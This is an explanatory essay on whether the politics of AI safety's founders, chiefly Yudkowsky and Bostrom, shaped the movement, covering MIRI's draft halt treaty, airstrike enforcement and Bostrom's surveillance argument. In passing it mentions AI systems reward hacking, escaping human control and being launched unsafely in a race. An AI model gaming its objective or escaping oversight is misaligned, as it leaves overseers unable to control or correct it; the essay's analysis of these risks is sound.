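# Have the political views of AI safety's founders shaped the movement?

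## The founders, their politics and the four claims in dispute

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, charities, funders and campaigners who want to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe, including human extinction. It took shape after 2000 around two writers: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who wrote at length about reasoning and machines, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. Governments and AI companies now listen to its members, and critics are re-examining what its founders believed. Critics variously describe the founders as libertarians, technocrats (people who want experts to rule instead of elected or accountable bodies), eugenicists or authoritarians, and say their politics still shape what the movement fears and what it asks governments to do. Members reply that the critics misread old texts, mistake people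 close to the movement for members, or attack individuals instead of their arguments.

"AI safety" also has a broader use. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast the "Catastrophic Conception", which they find to be as old as the phrase itself, with one that covers any harm from AI systems. They argue against drawing a sharp line between the two. The dispute over the founders concerns people who work on catastrophic risks.

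### The communities around AI safety

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked at the movement's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

The rationalists gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), hoping to reason better, chiefly by noticing their own biases and putting probabilities on their beliefs. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), includes the use of "evidence and careful reasoning" in his definition. EA became a main source of money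 and staff for AI safety.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and people can hold it without joining a movement. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many longtermists put great weight on existential risks because extinction would prevent all later generations from ever living, and many of them name AI as the leading existential risk this century. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) uses the term to cover not only extinction but also the loss of humanity's long-term potential. A tyranny that never ended could count as such a loss.

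A person can hold one of these positions without the others. Plenty of effective altruists give their money to malaria charities, and someone who expects AI to kill everybody within twenty years can object to that without a theory of the far future. Outsiders still tend to merge the groups. Rao (2026), who has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly two decades and counts many of them as friends, calls them all the "EA formation" in *EA Safety*. Merging them is a problem in this dispute because a charge against the commenters on one blog can end up attached to a charity whose staff never read that blog.

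### From the Singularity Institute to the AI laboratories

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically extend human lifespans and abilities. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom joined in the 1990s, and the two often corresponded.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says that by 2003 Yudkowsky had realized such an AI would not automatically share human values. Most of the institute's research then moved to that problem, which the field later named alignment.

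Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005, funded by a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the entrepreneur James Martin. Its early work dealt mainly with the ethics of human enhancement. In November 2006 it helped to start Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote. According to *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom 2019), Yudkowsky moved in 2009 to a new community blog, LessWrong, which he seeded with daily posts. Also in 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Sandberg says that its chapter on AI kept growing and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014).

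Effective altruism developed alongside FHI. Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's first hires, met MacAskill in 2009, and together they set up Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities. Their concern then was world poverty, but Ord and much of the movement later turned to the long-run future, and funding followed. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. By July 2022 it had also given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

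The laboratories had links to the same circle. Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in 2011, soon after co-founding DeepMind. Sam Altman praised *Superintelligence*, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the "doomer" canon with inspiring him to found OpenAI. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at FHI, and Ough writes that they then helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method used for every major language model.

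Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with the philosophy faculty. FHI noted in its closing statement that leading AI laboratories and government agencies now pursued its topics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has given up on solving alignment in time and now argues that AI development should stop until someone solves it.

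### Who counts as a founder

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that AI safety "originates with" philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but the worry is older than either of them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of a catastrophe in "the dominance of the machine" in a 1960 essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, also trace the field to mid-century problems of control theory, though they add that a particular community motivated by existential risk largely populates it today.

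*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists several other routes into AI safety. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In April 2014 Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, published a widely noticed warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grant-making body, followed in May. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who spent decades developing neural networks and did as much as anyone to make them work, joined the public warnings only in 2023.

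Russell and the others did not arrive at their views wholly independently of the founders. Russell gave the keynote at an FHI conference in Oxford in 2013, and Tallinn occasionally visited Bostrom's office. But Hinton's career did not grow out of the Extropian mailing list.

"Founder" best fits the writers and organisers who set the movement's first agenda, above all Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The people who paid for the work are funders. They include the investor Peter Thiel, who gave money early on and later made accusations against the movement. A funder's politics may also have mattered, but through a different mechanism, and evidence about Thiel's opinions is not evidence about Yudkowsky's.

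### Four claims that travel together

Critics and defenders often argue about four claims as though they were one:

1. Belief: the founders held the politics that critics attribute to them.
2. Influence: those politics shaped the movement.
3. Present proposals: what the movement demands today is authoritarian.
4. Credibility: the movement's origins discredit its warnings.

Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, moves directly from the rationalists' history to whether their alumni deserve public trust on AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) moves within a few paragraphs from "deep ties to eugenics" to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish now. Defenders also connect past and present, but they start from the value of the work. According to Bristow and colleagues, they reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who developed the idea believed. If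 that is right, it answers the credibility claim but leaves open whether the founders held the views in question and whether those views influenced the movement.

An invented example shows how one of the claims can be true while another is false. A retired engineer wants the town below an old dam to have a hereditary mayor, and he starts a society to warn that the dam will burst. His letters prove that he holds this political view, so the belief claim is true. But the members joined because they had seen cracks in the dam, and they would have run the same campaign under any leader, so the influence claim is false.

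Now suppose that the engineer despised the elected council, and that the society has therefore always raised private money for repairs instead of lobbying. His politics did shape the society, but collecting donations coerces nobody, so the claim about present proposals fails. Suppose instead that the society now demands a board of engineers with power to evict residents without appeal. Most people would call that authoritarian, but the dam may still be about to burst. Anyone who concludes that the dam is sound merely because a monarchist was the first to warn about it commits the genetic fallacy.

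### Three senses of "authoritarian"

Much of the argument about present proposals depends on what "authoritarian" means. People use the word in at least three ways: to mean rejecting democracy, favouring coercive enforcement or mass surveillance, or deciding for others without their consent.

Something can easily fit one of these senses without fitting the others. An elected parliament can send police to shut a laboratory, which is both coercive and democratic. A hereditary ruler can tax lightly and spy on nobody. A company that releases a dangerous product imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and it can do so without police or a theory of government. In that last sense, the charge applies to the firms racing to build advanced AI at least as readily as to the people who want to stop them.

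Coercion also comes in degrees. Every law depends on some coercion, so pointing out that a ban on AI development would need enforcement shows very little. The amount of force and surveillance a proposal requires, and who could stop it, matter more. A person may also want experts to control one dangerous technology, much as many countries let a central bank set interest rates, without wanting to abolish elections.

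The founders' circle treated tyranny as a danger in its own right. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, covered totalitarianism alongside asteroids and nuclear war. This is only weak evidence against the idea that they were indifferent to freedom, because people who fear one kind of tyranny have often adopted the methods of another.

### What would show influence

Nobody seriously disputes that the founders' ideas shaped the field. Roytburg and Miller trace a line from the founders' philosophical worries to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that recast them as engineering problems. One item on its list, "negative side effects", relates to Bostrom's imagined factory AI that converts the Earth into paperclips. Critics who allege political influence must also show that a founder's views about states, markets or who should rule changed what the movement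 fears or wants. Few political convictions are visible in a problem like reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the task.

The most direct evidence would be a text in which a founder ties a priority to a political premise, for instance by arguing for a line of research on the ground that governments cannot be trusted. If the argument still holds when that premise is removed, it does not depend on the founder's politics.

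If a founder's politics changed and the movement's aims changed in the same direction soon afterwards, that would also suggest influence. MIRI has changed course several times, and it attributes those changes to faster progress in AI in 2017, slow progress on alignment by 2020, and the public discussion that followed ChatGPT in 2023. MIRI is not neutral about its own motives, but a critic who prefers a political explanation still has to find a political change that came shortly before one of these shifts.

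Both sides tend to forget that money could also explain changes in a research agenda, and from outside it can be hard to tell whether a grant or a conviction caused them. Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the start and warns that the account is not unbiased, says the institute dropped enhancement around 2010 because other topics looked more important, but concedes that in the early years its researchers sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Between 2005 and 2016, a fifth of FHI's funding came from Amlin, a reinsurance company, and FHI studied systemic risk in insurance.

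To shape the movement, the founders' political views also needed a way to spread, and the critics have a stronger case on this point. The forums, career advice and prizes that Ahmed and colleagues describe could pass a political assumption from one generation of members to the next as easily as a technical one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes from their study a warning about "monoculture" in a close-knit group with outsized influence over policy. To show that political views did spread this way, one would have to find the same assumption among both the founders and later members.

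The remaining test is whether people with other politics reach different priorities. The obvious group to compare is AI ethics researchers, who study discrimination and other harms that AI systems already cause. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Bristow and colleagues also see a difference in values, with safety researchers leaning utilitarian and ethics researchers egalitarian. But they trace the quarrel partly to a factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control, and the two fields also grew out of different academic disciplines. Because the gap has several causes, it is weak evidence on its own that politics shapes priorities.

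A better comparison would look at people who think AI is as dangerous as the founders do but have different politics. Russell, Hinton and Bengio are the natural candidates, and surveys offer a broader check. If these people ask governments for much the same things as the founders, the founders' politics explain little. If they ask for something else, the influence claim is stronger, with some allowance for the fact that Russell, at least, had been on Bostrom's platform in Oxford before his own warning appeared.

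## Eliezer Yudkowsky's libertarianism and his call for a worldwide ban

In his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", people who mix libertarian and liberal views and grew up on the science fiction of Robert Heinlein. In it he also asks the great powers for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any human. If a country defies the ban and diplomacy fails, he wants them to destroy its data centre with conventional weapons. Some critics blame his libertarianism for the years when the movement expected little from governments, and others call such a ban totalitarian.

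### Yudkowsky's politics in his own words

The essay opens with a line Yudkowsky read as a child, in which the humorist P. J. O'Rourke says that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky took from it the lesson that "Government is violence."

As an adult, Yudkowsky gave a more practical reason for his libertarianism. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, written for the libertarian magazine Cato Unbound, he doubted Michael Shermer's claim that his libertarianism rested on the science of human nature. According to the magazine's summary, Yudkowsky leans libertarian because governments have so often proved inept, uncaring or malicious. Better government can change a view with that basis more easily than it can change the view that all taxation is theft.

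Yudkowsky was never a purist about libertarianism. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, Yudkowsky (2007) discussed Robin Hanson's proposal for shops that could sell products the government bans. He called the arguments for it, including the right to individual liberty, excellent, but also thought the shops would probably kill at least one stupid and innocent person. According to the summary in LessWrong's rerun of the essay, he was surprised when readers concluded that he opposed the idea. He argued that people do not choose how intelligent they are, so an honest supporter of the shops should count the harm to their victims as a drawback instead of being tough-minded about it.

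Yudkowsky leaned against regulating technology. In an old remark quoted by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, he complained that regulators have been too cautious because the many deaths caused by regulation go unnoticed, while the few that follow from its absence are visible. But he made exceptions even before he called for an AI treaty. In early 2023 he recalled having supported an international ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and accepted that police or even soldiers might have to shut down laboratories working on superpathogens.

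So the critics who call him a libertarian are right. Nothing in these texts rejects elections or proposes that experts should rule.

### The norm against party politics

Yudkowsky's best-known advice about politics was to practise reasoning on other subjects. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer", an early essay whose title became a watchword on LessWrong, he called politics important but "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality". He said a writer could discuss attempts to ban evolution from schools, for example, but should not blame the whole Republican Party for them, since some readers might be Republicans. He added that he was not asking anyone to be apolitical.

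Many readers drew a broader lesson from the essay's title than its text supports. Members of the community have complained for years that others treat the essay as a rule to ignore politics altogether.

A rule like that can keep a group's initial opinions from being challenged. If the early members mostly assumed that governments bungle things, avoiding politics gave them little occasion to debate that assumption. One effective altruist, commenting under a post by Matthew Barnett, suspected that the norm had combined with a "latent libertarianism" on early LessWrong. The commenter admitted to relying on social experience and intuition, and nobody in the exchange offered better evidence.

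### Why MIRI bet on research and not on governments

For most of its history, MIRI tried to solve alignment with a small group of researchers and did not lobby for laws to slow AI down. A commenter on Barnett's post about how society would respond to AI risk agreed that the movement had underrated that response, and gave several reasons. The first was that the Bay Area rationalist scene was "a hive of techno-optimistic libertarians", whose philosophy led them to expect that governments would not know what to do and would therefore do nothing. The commenter later apologised for being harsh and conceded that this was a broad stereotype.

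Barnett's reply is the best objection to the theory. He wrote that he shares the libertarian bias, and that this had led him to expect governments to regulate a frightening new technology, probably clumsily. He quoted an old joke about how officials respond to a crisis: something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done. Most libertarians complain that the state meddles too much, so the movement must have had some further reason to expect it to do nothing while companies built dangerous machines.

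According to the commenter, many early members expected AI to go from harmless to overwhelming so fast, perhaps in days or weeks, that there would be no warning and no time to legislate. Anyone who believes this has reason to bet on a technical team getting the first system right, whatever their politics.

But one piece of direct testimony supports the other side. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has written that he spent years on technical research "in part because I don't expect government intervention to work here". He says he turned to governments as a last resort after the research did not pan out. This is close to the direct evidence of influence that critics need, but Soares says these doubts were part of his motive, and he attributes them to the ambition of the actions required and the many ways they could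 go wrong. A social democrat who had watched thirty years of climate negotiations might doubt government intervention for the same reasons.

In an interview recorded the day after he first called for a halt in the press, Yudkowsky said he had assumed the idea had no popular support. Friends then told him that people outside the technology industry, when they heard about the danger of AI, often said that maybe nobody should build it. His pessimism about voters may have come as much from the people around him as from any theory of government. By 2026 he was admitting that he had also been wrong about politicians. Some of them had added a limit on chip exports to a draft national ban on new data centres, and he thinks his advice may have prompted the addition. He wrote afterwards that politicians are sometimes far more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe.

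A critic on LessWrong makes a related complaint about who joined the movement. The critic argues that somebody chose at some point to build "a libertarian-leaning techie community", and that the choice backfired because rationalists and their friends later played a big role in building AI and investing in it. In the critic's view, a left-leaning movement with experience of protest might have opposed the companies from the start. Another member, who claims to be further left than most of the community, replied that an alliance with the left would have made AI safety a partisan cause and burdened it with positions on many unrelated disputes.

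The complaint is plausible when applied to recruitment. Blogs about probability, economics and machine minds attract programmers, and programmers get jobs at AI companies. It would take surveys to show whether many of them were libertarians. But the critic doesn't identify a moment when anyone made the choice, and a movement of left-wing programmers might well have taken the same jobs.

### The 2023 article in TIME

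In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky responded in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He expected making superhuman AI safe to take decades and thought humanity would get only one attempt.

The moratorium he described was indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every sale of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and shut down the large GPU clusters. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as methods improved. He would have liked to exempt AI trained purely on biology, but would drop the exemption if it caused trouble. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".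 He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Opponents shortened his proposal to "bombing datacenters" or even "nuking" them, and Yudkowsky has objected ever since that he wrote neither. He is right about "nuking", because running a risk that an enemy will use nuclear weapons is different from using them. He also regards the taboo on their first use as one of the great postwar achievements.

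David Mathers raised a more careful objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, under excerpts from the article. He pointed out that Yudkowsky would attack countries that had never signed a treaty, so the strikes could not count as enforcing one. Another member compared the plan with the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that a country that openly built biological weapons without joining the convention could also expect a response, possibly a military one. A third noted that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war, and a fourth answered that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

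Much of the disagreement was about how likely catastrophe was. One member, who put the chance below 20 per cent, called the plan insane at that probability but accepted that it made sense for someone who was more than 99 per cent sure. Two people with the same politics could therefore disagree about the airstrikes only because they estimated the risk differently.

### What a halt would monitor

MIRI's technical governance team spent 2025 working out the details. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Scher (2025) called for a global "Halt", a moratorium that states would enforce together, potentially for decades, and for an "Off Switch", the technical and legal ability to shut down dangerous projects. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed tools that a halt might use. Most concern chips, factories and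 data centres, but the list also includes limiting sales of gaming hardware and other consumer machines, tracking the location and employer of key researchers, and monitoring researchers' computers. The three describe these measures together as a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", though they hope that states could leave consumer machines unrestricted.

A full draft treaty followed in November. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) measure training in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs, and hardware against the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They offer all their numbers as best guesses.

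| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved methods and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
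| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility, within 120 days |
| Making and selling AI chips | Only with tracking from the factory onwards |
| Research on stronger general AI or more efficient AI chips | Forbidden or closely monitored |

The upper threshold is below the compute used to train models already on the market when the team wrote. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster therefore could not get very far, and very few individuals would own enough hardware to come under the rules.

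The ban on research, which looks like the harshest part of the proposal, is meant to keep the other restrictions from having to tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes sixteen chips today would take less than one chip in three years, and inspectors would have to search ordinary people's computers. The team thinks this might be impossible and would in any case be wrong. The ban would avoid it by stopping the research that pushes the threshold down.

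Enforcing that part means monitoring people. Each state would punish its own researchers for doing, teaching or publishing forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics, track where they are employed, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, so the number of people monitored closely could be small. In a footnote, it suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

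### Who would enforce it, and against whom

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Each of the two would hold a veto. They would appoint the head of the technical body that sets the thresholds, and could amend the treaty for all members by agreeing between themselves. Other members could recommend changes, but the council could ignore them.

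The draft treaty allows the use of force under the heading "Protective Actions". Any member could act against any state or group, whether or not it has joined the treaty, on credible evidence that the target was developing superintelligence or was about to. Except in emergencies, members are to try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. After that, they may sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy hardware by military means. They must explain publicly what they are attacking and when they will stop, and they may not annex territory or change a regime.

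The weak point is supervision. The council would have to approve an ordinary inspection of a suspicious site beforehand, but would review an airstrike only afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, while a smaller country could not.

The draft may also now be too mild by its own logic. It concentrates on preventing training, but Scher and colleagues write that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could have taken down the American power grid if misused. If he is right, such a model may already exist.

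### Law against private violence

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Commentators had argued that anyone who really believed AI would cause human extinction would have to approve of such attacks. Yudkowsky's answer begins with the O'Rourke quotation but departs from it by arguing that a decent state's violence comes from a short list of known sources and follows rules. People can learn these rules and avoid the violence by obeying them, for example by paying their taxes. Most people see a moral difference between such state violence and banditry, and he has come to agree.

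He then argues that private violence could not work even for someone without scruples. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind tomorrow, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its share of the chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would delay human extinction a little but save nobody. He concludes that a ban must be worldwide to achieve anything, and that only states acting together can impose one.

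Some readers disputed the idea that states use force predictably. One commenter cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules that the king himself was breaking. The example shows that a state can act capriciously while people outside it act on principle. Yudkowsky's practical argument still holds, because it depends on how easily companies and executives can be replaced. But the objection does apply to the treaty, whose force would be predictable only as long as the American and Chinese governments kept to its terms. Since Yudkowsky's libertarianism came from the record of governments, he has to explain why these two would.

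His defence of the airstrikes relies on the same idea of predictability. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell it sincerely that the United States and China were terrified, and that the data centre would be destroyed if it kept running. He believes that wars often start because one side misjudges what the other will do, and gives Hitler's invasion of Poland as a possible example. The warning is meant to make a strike unnecessary. It could fail, and he accepts that North Korea might respond with a nuclear weapon, although he doubts it would.

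### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Yudkowsky offers a rule of thumb to explain how someone who distrusts the state can consistently call for a worldwide ban. A product that endangers only willing customers is their own business. One that harms bystanders is a matter for cities and countries, which can try different laws, and one that kills people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties. Soares makes a fuller argument, which goes roughly as follows.

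1. Your right to swing your fist ends at my nose. Libertarians can stop an assault without giving up any principle.
2. Pollution is also a harm. If a neighbour's factory fills the air with lead dust, the neighbour should pay for the damage, and a high enough bill will lead the factory to clean up.
3. Imposing a risk is a harm too. A person who keeps the winnings of a gamble and leaves others with losses too large to repay is stealing from them, so anyone who takes such risks should carry insurance.
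4. Ordinary insurance pays out after the disaster. After an extinction nobody is left to collect, so the payment has to come beforehand and go to every person at risk.
5. AI developers are imposing a large risk of death on everyone alive, and they are not paying for it.
6. They should therefore pay or stop.
7. No institution on Earth can calculate and collect these premiums. States do exist, and alliances of states have restrained dangerous technology before, so a shutdown that states enforce is the best available substitute.

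A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows why the sixth step amounts to a ban. If a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and each life is valued at a million dollars, the premium is $80 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year.

The first three steps are standard libertarian positions that most other people would also accept, but the fourth is harder. Soares notes that aircraft already impose a tiny risk on the people whose houses they fly over, and that a strict libertarian might charge the airlines for it. But some people would refuse any price, and if each had a veto, nobody could fly. Somebody has to set a price that binds even those who refuse it, and whoever does so begins to resemble a government. A fair charge to AI developers would also have to credit them for the lives AI might save, which Soares's sketch leaves out.

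The fifth step is a claim about machines, and people who reject it will reject the conclusion whatever their politics. A libertarian who accepts every earlier step can still reject the seventh. An AI company's debt to me does not obviously entitle two governments to monitor a scientist who has endangered nobody. Soares partly concedes this. He would prefer a world in which no civilised person would trade with reckless firms, and he turns to states because "governments are the tools we have". He has shown that a libertarian may demand that the companies stop, but not that a libertarian must accept this particular way of stopping them.

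### The charge of totalitarianism

From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* makes the accusation in its title. Its author, who gives his name as Brian, was attacking a different proposal, a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They favoured licences and oversight for advanced models over a worldwide halt. They identify three problems: models develop unexpected abilities, are hard to make safe after release and spread easily. Brian calls all three synonyms for freedom. He expects regulators to capture the companies and then use them to censor people.

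He also grants that targeting AI and hardware companies "doesn't include normal users", and for that reason prefers the plan to what he thinks AI ethics campaigners want. This is a large concession given the title, because totalitarian governments try to control every part of life, and by his own account this scheme would leave most people alone. His fear that powers over a few companies could spread to everybody else is reasonable, but it concerns what might come later.

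MIRI's proposals are a better target, and *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a libertarian critique, criticises them directly. It calls the list of technical requirements an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warns that chip tracking and remote kill switches would invite corruption and abuse. It recommends voluntary measures such as open research, bounties, private certification, prediction markets and liability insurance. It accepts that central control may work faster in a sudden crisis, but expects decentralised methods to do better in the long run. Several of these measures would be useful regardless, but they are weakest in the case that worries MIRI, where a company or state stands to gain enormously by ignoring the voluntary norm and a single violation could kill everyone.

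Yudkowsky answers the charge by pointing to the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building them. Proliferation was far slower than the pessimists had forecast, and nobody had to live under the daily orders of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He adds that a rule against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to build a superintelligence would add very little to the restrictions nearly everyone already lives under.

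The nuclear precedent shows that states can restrict a technology for decades while ordinary life goes on, but not that they can restrict it perfectly. Scher and colleagues themselves list India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as countries that got the bomb anyway. Their treaty has to succeed every time, because they believe that one escaped superintelligence would be catastrophic. The critics' worry is strongest here, because a standard of zero failures creates pressure for more inspection and earlier force than the nuclear regime has used.

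Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty's powers. They reply that carrying on as now is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with nobody able to remove them. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't reassure anyone who doesn't. The treaty's powers are also just as coercive even if the alternative is dangerous.

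### The four claims

The charge that Yudkowsky is a libertarian is true, but these texts do not support the charge that he rejects democracy. The case partly supports the claim that his politics influenced the movement. Soares's testimony connects low expectations of government with the years MIRI spent on technical research, but the forecast of very fast progress would also have been a reason to focus on that research. The later turn to governments is poor evidence that politics determined strategy, because it went against Yudkowsky's inclinations, and he and Soares attribute it to failed research and a public more receptive than they had expected.

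Whether the present proposals are authoritarian depends on what the word means. Elected governments could adopt the treaty by ordinary means, so it does not require anyone to reject democracy. It would involve heavy coercion and close surveillance of a small group, though far less than the universal monitoring that Bostrom has considered. It would also allow two powers to rewrite the rules for every member, and to bomb a country that had never joined, without the consent of those affected. AI firms also act without others' consent, which is an argument for stopping them, but smaller countries would still have no vote under the treaty.

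Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide ban goes against his usual libertarian politics, which is some evidence that he means it. This doesn't support the credibility claim, because his sincerity isn't evidence either way about whether superintelligence would kill us.

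## Nick Bostrom's argument about surveillance and world government

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom considered what it would take to watch everyone on Earth all the time. MIRI's draft treaty, by comparison, would put a few thousand AI researchers under close watch. Critics treat Bostrom's paper as proof that the movement's best-known philosopher wants a world police state, and Peter Thiel later used it in his case against the movement. Defenders answer that Bostrom only worked out what would follow if a hypothesis about technology were true.

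### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

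In his main example, Bostrom changes one fact about nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his hypothetical, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close the physics departments, but somebody would work out the method or leak it. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, police raid private homes, and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials.

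The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
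2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means harm at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. That is far short of extinction, though 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

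### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | A more sensitive climate, which warms by 15 or 20 degrees |
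| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users misjudge | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

Bostrom discusses AI only briefly in the paper, and most of his examples are nuclear or biological. He mentions AI as one possible source of Type 2a dangers, and in a footnote he describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless.

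The argument for surveillance depends mainly on Type 1. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

### Why Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world, starting with limits on technology. He thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster, because it would mean permanent stagnation. He favours slowing particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For instance, he would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make it easier for more countries to get nuclear weapons. Such a policy gives the world more time, but it does not help for long if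 destruction stays easier than defence.

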